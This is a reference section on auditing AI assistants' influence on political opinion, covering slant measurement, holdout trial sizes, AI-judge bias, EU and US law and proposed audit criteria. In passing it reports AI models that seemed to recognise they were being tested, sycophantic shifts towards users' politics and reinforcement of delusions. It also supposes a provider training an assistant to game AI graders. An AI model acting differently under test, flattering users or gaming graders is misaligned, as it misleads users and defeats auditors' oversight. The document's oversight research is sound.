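The truth objection therefore rules out any ban on assistants changing public opinion, but it is compatible with oversight. If a company says its assistant changes minds only by informing people, outsiders should be able to check that factual claim.

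## Measuring influence across a whole user population

To check whether an assistant changes minds only by informing people, an auditor would need to estimate every term in the net-shift formula. No single test measures them all, so the table lists a method for each. The table also includes slant, which is not in the formula, because a company would need to measure it to know what it would have to correct.

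| Quantity | Method | Who can do it now |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Label a sample of conversations by subject and count the people who had a political one | Providers, or researchers with a panel of volunteers |
| Slant | Have people from both parties rate answers without knowing which model wrote them | Anyone |
| Slant in personalised answers | Field audit | Researchers with volunteers |
| Effect per person | Randomised holdout, followed by a survey | Providers, and academics if the effect is large |
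| Persistence | Repeat the survey weeks and months later | The same |
| Network amplification | Assign whole towns to a version instead of individuals | Providers |

### Reach

A provider can draw a random sample of conversations, have a language model label each one's subject, and give its staff only the totals, so that nobody has to read users' messages. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) uses 250,000 conversations from one week to estimate that about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude included a request for a voting recommendation. That is at most 25 conversations in the sample, so another sample could easily give a noticeably different figure.

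The timing of the sample matters even more. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations with Claude on Election Day were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the earlier share. People who asked about judicial races and ballot measures were also much more likely to want help deciding. A good sample therefore covers the last days of a campaign and records the type of contest, since voters who know little about the candidates are probably the easiest to influence.

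These are shares of conversations, but the formula needs the share of people, which can be very different. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* examined a year of ChatGPT conversations from 73,852 American volunteers. Only 7.8% of the conversations involved politics, government or law, but 47% of the people had at least one that did. The estimate also depends on the definition of "political", because 53% of those political conversations concerned the user's own taxes, benefits, papers or legal situation. Volunteers may differ from other users, but the project shows that researchers can estimate reach without a provider's help.

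Labelling errors can badly distort the count of a rare subject. Suppose 0.5% of conversations are about elections, and the model wrongly gives that label to 0.5% of the others. The measured share will be about 1%, and about half of the labelled conversations won't be about elections. Researchers can correct for this by checking a sample of the labels with users who have agreed to share their conversations.

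### Slant, with and without personalisation

Researchers can measure slant by collecting several models' answers to the same questions, removing the models' names and asking people from both parties which way each answer leans. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall did this on a large scale. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 Americans made 180,126 evaluations of 24 models on 30 topics, or about 18 per person. They compared the answers head-to-head, which makes slight differences in emphasis easier to notice.

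Comparisons between models can't reveal a slant that all of them share, so researchers need to include fixed reference texts, such as a summary that supporters and opponents of a tariff wrote together.

Field audits extend the method to personalised answers, but they have to protect participants' privacy. In its audit of ChatGPT, the Algorithms+Elections Project let participants read every answer before sharing it and hide any part of it. Software then removed other sensitive details. The passages people hide may be the most personalised ones, in which case the audit would underestimate the effect of ChatGPT's memory.

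### Effect per person

A provider can measure the effect of its assistant's emphasis with a randomised holdout:

1. It chooses users at random and divides them into two groups. One keeps the current version, and the other gets a version with the same facts but a more even emphasis.
2. It keeps everything else about the two versions identical for the whole trial.
3. It surveys both groups about the tariff and other issues, without mentioning the assistant.
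4. It subtracts one group's average from the other's.

The comparison has to include everyone in each group. If the researchers compared only people who kept using the assistant, the assistant's political slant could have affected who remained. The result also depends on which alternative version serves as the baseline.

The smaller the effect, the more people the trial needs. Researchers usually want 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting an effect that really exists. With n people in each group, chance alone typically makes the difference between the two averages wrong by √(2/n) standard deviations. To have 80% power at the usual level of significance, the true effect, d, must be 2.8 times as large as this typical error. Setting d = 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

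people per group = 15.7 / d²

| Effect to detect (SD) | People per group | An effect of this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | about 120 | One openly persuasive conversation about basic income |
| 0.14 | about 800 | GPT-4o's default summaries of history |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 | About 4 people in 100 change sides |
| 0.034 | about 13,600 | Eight weeks of quiet argument |
| 0.01 | about 157,000 | About 4 people in 1,000 change sides |

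A university team can recruit the 3,140 people needed to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.01 takes 314,000 people, more than four times as many as took part in the largest persuasion study described earlier. A provider with 100 million users could reach that number with about 1 in 300 of its users. An effect of 0.01 could still matter in a close election. If the assistant reached 20% of 150 million voters and 40% of the effect lasted, about 48,000 people would vote differently.

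Many users won't ask about politics during a trial, which dilutes the measured effect. If an effect of 0.14 occurs only among the 20% who do ask, the average over all users is 0.028, and the trial needs about 20,000 people per group instead of 800. To avoid this, the provider can wait to assign users to a version until they first ask a political question.

Surveying people before the trial also helps, because most of the variation in their opinions existed beforehand. If the correlation between earlier and later answers is 0.8, adjusting for the earlier answers removes 64% of the variance in the later ones. A trial with about 56,500 people per group can then detect an effect of 0.01 standard deviations.

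Votes are harder to study than opinions on a scale. In an evenly divided electorate, a change of 1 percentage point in vote choice is 0.02 standard deviations, and detecting it takes about 39,000 people per group. Detecting a net shift of 0.08 points directly would take about 6 million per group. Researchers therefore have to estimate the terms of the formula separately and multiply them, and an error in any term carries over to the result.

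### Persistence and spread

To measure how long the effect lasts, a provider gives both groups the same version when the trial ends and surveys them again a month later and several months after that. If the groups kept their different versions, the assistant's new answers would renew the effect, and the surveys would measure continuing influence instead.

Follow-up surveys need more people than the first survey. If an effect of 0.1 standard deviations fades to 40% of its original size, researchers must detect an effect of 0.04, which takes about 9,800 people per group. If half of the participants stop responding, the trial must start with twice that number. The people who stop may also differ between the groups, for instance because a slanted answer annoyed some of them.

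Users also influence one another, which contaminates a holdout. Suppose the current version moves its users by 1 point, and their posts and conversations then move everyone around them, including the people in the holdout, by another 0.3 points. The users have moved by 1.3 points and the holdout by 0.3, so the trial's estimate is 1 point, which leaves out the 0.3 points that spread from person to person.

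A provider can avoid most of this by giving everyone in a town the same version and comparing towns. People in the same town tend to have similar views, so the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of people surveyed in each town and r is the correlation between two residents' views. With 1,000 people per town and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11. Detecting an effect of 0.1 then takes about 17,000 people per group rather than 1,570.

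In the example, the trial with towns would find an effect of 1.3 points. Dividing this by the 1 point from the trial with individuals gives a network amplification of 1.3. The estimate would still be somewhat low, because people also have friends in other towns.

### Experimenting on voters

These trials would influence real voters, possibly during an election. Comparing the current version with a more balanced one reduces this worry, because nobody receives a stronger slant than before. The direct effect of a trial spread over the whole country would also be tiny. If 157,000 people got the more balanced version and 4 in 1,000 of them changed sides, that would be about 630 people, or an average of fewer than two per US House district. A trial in a few towns could have a much larger local effect, so a provider should keep it away from close races.

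Companies already change their assistants without asking users, and a trial mainly adds a measurement of the result. This is a fair defence of comparing versions, but it doesn't justify linking people's conversations to a survey of their political views, because someone who uses an assistant for homework hasn't agreed to that.

Telling participants in advance that the trial is about political slant could spoil it, because they would look for slant. A reasonable compromise is to ask people to join a study of different versions of the assistant, explain the purpose afterwards and let them withdraw their data. An independent ethics board should approve the plan, as Princeton's did for the field audit. Even then, the trial may have some effect on participants' friends, who did not agree to take part.

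Someone could also misuse the results of a successful trial. A company that learned which emphasis moves which voters could influence an election more effectively. Publishing the overall results would give everyone the same knowledge, and not breaking them down by type of voter would make them less useful for targeting.

### AI judges with a shared bias

People can't rate millions of answers, so auditors often leave most of the rating to AI models. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some support for this by comparing how 13 language models, three doctoral students and 165 online workers labelled texts from 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another. When a model disagreed with the students, the students had usually disagreed among themselves too.

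AI judges can agree with one another and still share a bias. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had three AI judges score a left-leaning, a right-leaning and a balanced text from −100 (right) to 100 (left). The judges agreed closely, but they gave the balanced text an average of 15.5. In the main test, seven of the eight models scored between about 25 and 39, and Grok scored −8. If the balanced text really was balanced and the same error applied to every score, the correct scores would be about 9 to 23 for the seven models and −23 for Grok.

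This error made the models look further left than they were. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, also found that models frequently labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. A left-leaning judge could also make the opposite error by mistaking its own position for the centre, so auditors shouldn't assume that they know the direction of a judge's bias. They can estimate it by having people from both parties rate some of the same answers.

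Adding more judges does not remove a bias they share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that AI judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's description of itself, while people's ratings of the same samples did not. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most AI judges also gave too much credit to other models from their own family, even with a detailed scoring guide. Neither result concerns politics, but both are reasons for a company not to use its own model as the only grader.

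Comparing the same model under two conditions is safer, because a steady bias in the scoring cancels out. Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* to measure how far models moved towards a user's politics. But small differences are harder to judge. Their three judges' scores correlated at 0.91 or higher for a model's starting position, but only at 0.38 to 0.76 for how far it moved when a user gave both an identity and an opinion.

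### Tests that miss what users see

Many auditors test models through the developer interface (API), which is cheaper than using the consumer apps but can give different results. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to the developer and app versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within seconds of each other. Across nine tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and flattery, the developer versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Adding publicly circulated copies of the apps' instructions, or changing the settings, did not reliably close the gap.

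An auditor can't correct for the difference between a model's developer version and its app by subtracting a fixed amount. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested how ChatGPT responded to a simulated user with delusions or conspiracy theories. GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a delusion, in the developer version as in the app. With GPT-5, the app was slightly worse.

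A provider can also update a model while a study is under way. When Kirgis and colleagues tested the same developer version again two months later, its behaviour had completely reversed. A provider can avoid this by freezing both versions for the length of a holdout. Outsiders can't, but they can repeat a fixed set of questions every day and look for sudden changes in the answers.

Even a correct count can mislead if political use is mixed into total traffic, as it is in OpenAI's estimate of bias across all ChatGPT responses. A more useful report would give the average slant of political responses and its direction.

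Users are unlikely to fill these gaps by reporting a slant. They asked for evidence in only 0.22% of the political conversations that Rutgers University collected, and mentioned an outside source in only 0.36%.

### Who may demand the data

Outsiders can rate answers and recruit volunteers without anyone's permission. They need the provider's cooperation or a legal right to get traffic data or run a holdout.

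An executive order of July 2025 allows American federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. *AI's Political Architecture*, by a co-author of the rating study, objected that the policy did not explain how to define or measure ideological bias, or how to avoid sliding into censorship. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to get documentation from vendors and a way for users to report biased answers, but it set no standard test or numerical limit for slant. The documents go to the agencies, and the rules don't cover the assistant a voter uses at home. The order also targets judgements that developers build in intentionally, so it may not cover slant that arises accidentally in training.

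The European Union gives outsiders stronger rights. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* added ChatGPT to the list of very large search engines on 31 August 2026. It is the first AI chatbot on the list, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with three articles that matter here:

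- Article 34 requires it to assess systemic risks, including negative effects on elections and public debate.
- Article 37 requires an independent audit of whether it meets its duties.
- Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data for studying those risks, and gives a wider group access to data that is already public.

Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that it is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The designation is based on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but ChatGPT answers many questions without searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat could count as a "related system" that OpenAI must include in its risk assessment. If ordinary chat doesn't count, the tariff answer might be covered only when ChatGPT looks up current prices.

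The right to public data may be of little use, because ChatGPT's answers appear in private accounts. Access to internal data is more promising. The organisation AlgorithmWatch is already using it to study whether Google's AI summaries harm news publishers. But the right to request data doesn't let researchers make OpenAI run a new holdout.

### Whether EU law has a gap

Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law leaves a "severe accountability gap", because a model that shifts the opinions in people's posts may be doing something harmful but still legal. Besides the DSA, they examine the EU's AI Act, which covers AI systems and the general-purpose models behind them. Four parts of that law could apply to political influence:

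- Article 5 bans manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and are likely to cause significant harm.
- Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose models to document how they trained and tested them.
- Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks.
- Annex III classes systems intended to influence elections or voting as high-risk.

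An accurate answer that begins with prices probably falls outside Article 5 and Annex III, because it isn't deceptive and the company doesn't intend to influence the vote. Tsirtsis and colleagues also find it unclear whether Article 53 requires developers to test for slant.

It is harder to decide whether Article 55 covers biased edits. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that they are a systemic risk, since the law's examples include false, illegal and discriminatory content. But the law's definition is broader than its examples and includes foreseeable harm to society as a whole. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025, meant to help developers comply, also lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks they should assess. The code describes this as a strategic distortion of what large populations believe or do, which fits a deliberate campaign much better than an accidental slant.

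Tsirtsis and colleagues understate the powers regulators already have. They omit ChatGPT's designation under the DSA and describe the AI Act as not yet in force, although it entered into force in August 2024 and has applied in stages since then. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

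Still, neither law sets a limit on slight political slant or clearly requires a company to measure its effect on a population. The Commission's new powers concern models, but the answers users receive also depend on instructions, search and memory. The DSA covers a whole service, but ChatGPT is the only stand-alone assistant on its list.

The DSA's protection for elections may also depend on evidence that outsiders can't easily get. Article 34 does not require harmful content to be false. Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that slanted edits could harm public debate and voting, but they think research must first establish the causal link. Detecting an effect as small as 0.01 standard deviations would require a holdout so large that only the provider could run it. A company could run one and let outside researchers lead the analysis, as Meta did in 2020, but neither law clearly requires it to.

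## Criteria for judging the audit's results

Suppose a company lets outside researchers run a holdout, and they find that its assistant shifts an election by 0.05 percentage points. Someone still has to decide whether that is too much. Media regulators make a similar judgement about broadcasters and newspapers, whose owners could also sway public opinion if they reached a large enough audience.

### How regulators judge media owners

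Britain has no fixed limit. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, defines media plurality partly as preventing any one owner or voice from having too much influence over public opinion. According to the UK Government's *Media Plurality Consultation 2013*, a minister may intervene in a merger to protect "a sufficient plurality of persons with control" of the media serving each audience. Ofcom always combines several measures, including how many news sources are available and how often people use them.

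Media Ownership Monitor's *Legal Assessment* (2025) explains that German law presumes a private television company has "dominant power of opinion" once its channels account for 30% of viewing over a year. A share of 25% can be enough if the company also dominates a related market, such as radio, the press or advertising. The authorities can then make the company give airtime to independent broadcasters or set up a programme advisory board, without having to show that it has misused its position. Germany's Constitutional Court expects lawmakers to act in advance because harmful developments in the media are hard to reverse.

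The German limit covers only television. Schmitz-Berndt (2025) reports in *KEK media concentration report documents new threats to diversity of opinion* that the KEK, the commission that applies the limit, considers the law inadequate now that platforms increasingly use AI to deliver content. But the limit is set as a share of viewing time, which can't be extended to AI assistants because people don't watch them.

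### Prat's index of media power

The economist Prat (2015), in *Media Power*, avoids this problem by starting with the individual voter. If a voter follows four news sources, on any mixture of television, paper and screens, each source gets a quarter of that voter's attention. A source the voter doesn't follow gets none. A company's attention share, a, is its average over all voters. Its power is

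power = a / (1 − a), up to a maximum of 1

Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, derive this formula from a worst case in which a media company puts all its coverage behind a candidate's opponent and wins over a share of the electorate equal to its attention share, a. If the candidate would have won a share s of the vote under fair reporting, they now keep only (1 − a) × s. The result is a tie when this equals one half, so s = 1 / (2(1 − a)). Under fair reporting, the candidate would have led by s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, which equals a / (1 − a).

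The index is therefore the largest lead that a company could erase. With an attention share of 20%, the index is 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25, so the company could turn a 62.5% to 37.5% defeat for its candidate into a tie.

The worst case assumes that voters take the news at face value, keep following the biased source and hear nothing different from its rivals. If only a fraction f of voters are this naive, the power falls to fa / (1 − fa). Prat calculated from 2012 American data that News Corp, the owner of Fox News, could erase a 22-point lead if all voters were naive. When he adjusted the model to match Fox News's measured effect on votes, 91% of voters were immune. Even then, News Corp had a 9% chance of swinging a presidential election.

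An assistant counts as a separate source, although publishers write much of what it cites. Prat treats Google News the same way because Google could change its algorithm to favour certain stories. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) reports that 10% of people in its international survey get news from chatbots every week, and 1% call AI their main source. These figures cover all chatbots combined. The table assumes that people who use chatbots for news also follow four other sources, unless stated otherwise.

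| Situation | Attention share | Largest lead erased if all voters are naive | If 9% are naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of people use chatbots | 2% | 2.0 points | 0.18 points |
| The same, but 1% of people use nothing else | 2.8% | 2.9 points | 0.25 points |
| Half of all people use one assistant | 10% | 11.1 points | 0.9 points |
| One assistant has the attention share the BBC had in 2017 | 34% | 51.5 points | 3.2 points |

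By this measure, chatbots are still far less powerful than broadcasters. Kennedy and Prat found that the leading news organisation in an average country had an attention share of about 12%. But news surveys and election polls probably miss many of the political answers that assistants give.

The index measures what a company could do if it used all its means to support one candidate, while the net shift measures what its assistant does now. An auditor needs both, because a company whose assistant gives faultless answers can still have a great deal of power, and a small company's assistant can have a strong slant.

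### Seven criteria

The criteria in the table are this reference's own proposal. Auditors measure slant against balanced reference texts, using the field audit's scale from −3 to +3.

| Criterion | What the auditor measures | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Share of adults who get a political answer from the assistant in a year | 10% or more, without an independent audit |
| Slant | Average slant of real political answers, including its direction | More than 0.1 points towards either side |
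| Net shift | Estimated net shift in a candidate's share of the vote, which changes the margin by twice as much | Enough to reverse 1 in 100 recent contests |
| Group differences | Average slant by users' party, language and political knowledge | More than 0.2 points between any two groups |
| Explanation | How much of the shift comes from accurate information | A balanced answer would cause less than half of the shift, and the shift doesn't match deliberation |
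| Control | The effect of changing one instruction, and who can change it | One person can push the slant past 0.1 points without a second approval and a public record |
| Similarity | Average slant of all large assistants, weighted by their users | More than 0.05 points towards either side |

**Reach** determines who needs an audit. Brown points out that a larger audience soon adds little to a speaker's self-respect but keeps adding to their political influence, because speakers compete for limited attention. The 10% threshold follows the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets its threshold at 45 million users, about a tenth of the EU's population. ChatGPT would probably exceed 10% in the United States. If 44% of adults use ChatGPT and 47% of them ask about politics in a year, as in the Rutgers sample, its reach is about 21%. On the same assumption, Gemini's is about 11% and Grok's about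 4%. Germany's 25% rule suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 5%, for companies that also own a large social network or search engine.

**Slant** needs a positive or negative sign because slants add up across a population only when they are in the same direction. The limit of 0.1 points is close to the difference that the field audit of ChatGPT detected, so auditors should be able to measure it. If ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, as they seem to have had in that audit, 1,000 independent answers give a margin of error of about 0.05 points. An assistant fails if its whole confidence interval is beyond the limit and passes if the whole interval is within it. Any other result is uncertain.

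The **net shift** matters because it can change who governs. The same shift can pass in one place and fail in another, depending on how many contests are close. Where 1 in 40 contests has a margin below 0.1 points, a net shift of 0.04 points, which changes the margin by 0.08 points, would reverse about 1 in 100 contests. Where only 1 in 500 is that close, reversing the same share would take a net shift of about 0.5 points, which changes the margin by 1 point. Both figures assume that margins up to one point are about equally common and that the shift favours the losing side half the time. A net shift in the plausible range for ordinary use, 0 to 0.12 points, could therefore fail only in places with many close contests.

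An average can hide **group differences**. An assistant might give balanced answers in English and slanted ones in Turkish, or move Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions. Prat notes that a company has more power if its audience includes many swing voters. Auditors should therefore report separate results for people with no party and people who know little about politics.

Under the **explanation** criterion, an assistant is not faulted for shifting people's views by simply informing them. The auditor compares it with a version that presents the same facts with more even emphasis, and checks how much of the shift remains. Luettgau and colleagues compared AI with web search and found that less than a tenth of the shift was specific to AI. On subjects with a recent Deliberative Poll, a company could instead show that its assistant moves people in the same direction as deliberation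 did, and by a similar amount. Hewitt and colleagues found that the association with deliberation also held within groups defined by party and by initial views, so auditors could make this comparison for each group.

**Control** covers what a company could do next. Almost any assistant would become slanted if its instructions told it to, so whether it fails this criterion depends mostly on who can change those instructions. The auditor should also try instructions that don't mention politics, since a line about "mainstream narratives" produced most of Grok's slant on abortion. A 2022 Bavarian law provides a precedent by saying that no individual may gain significant influence over a broadcaster's executive bodies through ownership. According to Media Ownership Monitor, this probably applies from 25% of the shares, whereas the old wording applied only from 50%.

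**Similarity** needs its own limit because users can't escape a shared slant by switching assistants. Prat suggests treating like-minded owners as one group and adding their attention shares. Two companies with 10% each could erase an 11-point lead separately or a 25-point lead together. The limit for a shared slant is half the limit for a single company. Suppose each of six large assistants has a measured slant of 0.08 points to the left. With 1,000 answers per assistant, each interval runs from 0.03 to 0.13, so every result is uncertain on its own. The average for all six has a margin of error of about 0.025 points, so the group clearly exceeds its limit.

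Auditors should also compare the sources that assistants use. Nielsen's *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* (2026) found that AI tools draw on a few news brands far more than search, social media or direct visits do. The comparison is rough, because the AI figures come from test questions in 2026 and most of the others from tracking real users in 2017. The favoured brands also differ between companies. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* describes a study by the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, in which ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, Britain's most widely used news source. Assistants that cite different sources can still share a slant, so comparing citations can't replace comparing answers.

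### From results to a response

The decision rule has four possible outcomes. If more than one applies, the strictest takes effect.

| Result of the audit | Response |
|---|---|
| Reach is below the limit, or the assistant passes every test | No action |
| The assistant fails on slant, net shift or group differences but passes on explanation; or it shares a slant with other assistants; or a result is uncertain | Disclosure |
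| The assistant fails on slant, net shift or group differences, and also on explanation | Correction |
| The assistant fails on control, or the company hasn't corrected an earlier failure | Outside oversight |

Disclosure means the company publishes the measurements, its guidelines for political answers and its own account of any slant. Correction means the company changes the assistant by a method of its choice and repeats the failed tests. Under outside oversight, an independent body sees every change to the political instructions and can test the assistant at any time, but it can't write or approve answers. This oversight resembles Germany's programme advisory boards more than its rule on airtime, since an assistant has no schedule with slots to give to others.

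The rule puts the burden of explanation on the company because the company has the data. If it declines to run a holdout, it can't show that accurate information caused the shift, so a clear slant leads to correction. Otherwise, a company could avoid correction by refusing to measure anything.

The KEK reports on media concentration every three years. That would be too infrequent for assistants, which companies can change overnight. A yearly audit, plus one before each national election, would be more suitable.

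### Four test cases

**Accurate facts that move opinion one way.** Suppose an assistant's answers about the tariff lower support for it by 2 points before a close referendum on it. A version with the same facts and more even emphasis lowers support by 1.8 points. The assistant may fail on net shift, but 90% of the shift comes from the facts, so the company would have to disclose the shift. If the more even version lowered support by only 0.5 points, three quarters of the shift would come from emphasis, and the company would have to correct it.

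Suppose two providers' assistants each reach 20% of voters. One moves its users 1 point to the left and the other 1 point to the right, and 40% of each change lasts until the election. Each provider causes a shift of 0.08 points, but in opposite directions, so the net shift is zero. The auditor still judges them separately, and both have to make corrections unless accurate information explains the shifts. The balance could easily end, because if one assistant grew to reach 30% of voters, a net shift of 0.04 points would appear without any change in its answers.

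Prat accepts that a biased source can do some good when it offsets others with the opposite bias. This is a reason to correct both assistants at the same time. If the auditor corrected only one, the other's slant would shift the election by 0.08 points, a worse overall result than leaving both alone.

An assistant that agrees with each user might lean left by 0.3 points when answering Democrats and right by 0.3 points when answering Republicans. With equal numbers of users, the average slant is zero, but the gap between the groups is 0.6 points, three times the 0.2-point limit. ChatGPT's memory would probably stay within the limit, since the field audit estimates that it would produce a gap of about 0.16 points. What the company should do depends on how the answers differ. If both groups get the same facts and the assistant only relates them to each user's stated priorities, the company only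 needs to disclose this, because users can decide whether they want it. If each group gets only the facts that suit it, the company has to correct the assistant, because a balanced answer would not have caused the same shifts.

**An assistant with no slant that one hidden instruction could change.** This assistant passes every test of its answers, but it fails on control if the company's chief executive could secretly add an instruction. The response is then outside oversight. The company can easily avoid any action by requiring a second person's approval and publishing each change, so the strictest response is less unfair than it may seem for a company with faultless answers. German law similarly restricts a broadcaster's power before the broadcaster has misused it.

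### Objections to the criteria

**Thresholds are arbitrary**, because nothing important changes when reach goes from 9.9% to 10.1%. American regulators have already lost a case over this kind of problem. In 2003 the Federal Communications Commission proposed an index that gave broadcast television a weight of 33.8%, radio 24.9% and newspapers 20.2%, and counted every outlet within a medium equally, however many people followed it. Prat reports that an appeals court struck the index down for "irrational assumptions and inconsistencies". Ofcom's 2015 framework, by contrast, explicitly rejected "bright lines" as triggers for intervention, according to an article published by the LSE (London School of Economics).

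Judging every case separately lets a powerful company argue over each one. The Media Reform Coalition's *Ofcom’s plurality framework* argues that a fixed threshold can trigger safeguards rather than act as a hard limit, and that it makes it harder for large media groups to influence policymakers. Crossing most of the limits proposed here likewise leads only to an audit or to publication.

The exact numbers in these criteria are still a matter of judgement. An auditor should fix them before seeing any results, and report whether halving or doubling them would change the outcome. Prat found that the values of the power index varied with the assumptions, but the ranking of companies hardly changed. Rankings of assistants may likewise be more reliable than any single pass-or-fail result.

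**Providers will train to the test.** The proposals in the benchmark by Hewitt and colleagues are public, so a company could easily prepare for them. Real traffic is harder to prepare for, and a company that trained its assistant to give balanced answers to whatever users ask would have achieved the audit's aim. The models that Törnberg and Schimmel questioned also seemed able to recognise that they were being tested, which is harder when the test uses real traffic.

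A company could still cheat, for example by training its assistant to write in a style that AI judges rate as balanced but human readers do not. Auditors can reduce this risk by having people from both parties rate a secret sample of the answers.

**A state auditor may impose its own politics.** Formal independence helps but may not be enough. The KEK's six experts serve five-year terms and take no instructions, yet the heads of Germany's state governments appoint them. Kennedy and Prat cite research suggesting that public broadcasters' vulnerability to political capture varies considerably between countries. An auditor set up by law could have the same weakness.

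Limiting what the auditor can do is therefore safer than relying on its good character. It should publish its methods and data so that universities, newspapers and rival parties can repeat its work. Raters from both parties should judge the slant, and the auditor should not be able to demand a particular answer. Someone still has to write the reference texts and decide which questions are political. Several auditors with different funders would be better than one, because disagreements between them would show how much the results depend on those choices.

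**Free-speech law may bar enforcement, depending on the country.** Germany's Constitutional Court reads the freedom of broadcasting as a duty to legislate and, according to Media Ownership Monitor, demands a "positive order" in which the range of opinions in society can be heard. American courts mostly read free speech as a limit on government. In 1974 the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In 2024, in a case about social media feeds, it said that a state may not interfere with private speech to bring about its own idea of ideological balance.

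If American courts treat an assistant's answers as the company's speech, they would probably strike down a law requiring companies to correct a slant. They could also strike down a law giving outside overseers access to internal instructions.

### If the law allows only disclosure

US law limits even disclosure requirements. Courts have accepted some requirements to state plain facts, especially in advertising. But in 2024 a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech. A required statement about an assistant's political slant could face the same objection, because any measure of slant rests on contested judgements.

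Reach and control would be the most durable criteria, because they concern facts. Companies can count the people who received political answers, and they already report their European user numbers to the European Commission. They can also publish their standing instructions, the date of each change and the job title of the person who approved it. Vermeulen and Lemoine mention a similar duty for advertising, under which OpenAI will have to publish a record of the ads it shows in ChatGPT in the EU. A public record of the instructions wouldn't stop an owner from slanting the answers, but it would make the change hard to hide.

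Another reason slant and similarity would remain as criteria is that outsiders can measure them without a company's help. Researchers can already ask every large assistant the same questions and publish ratings of the answers. Those questions may not match what users actually ask, so companies should at least disclose which political subjects users ask about and how often. Group differences would remain in part, because volunteers can share answers from their own accounts, though small language groups may be hard to recruit.

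The criteria for net shift and explanation would be hardest to apply, because both depend on large experiments that a company has to run. A disclosure law could make the company publish past experiments, but it would also give the company a reason not to run new ones. Researchers could still multiply estimates of reach, effect and persistence from smaller studies, but the result would be too uncertain to show whether an assistant had changed a close election.
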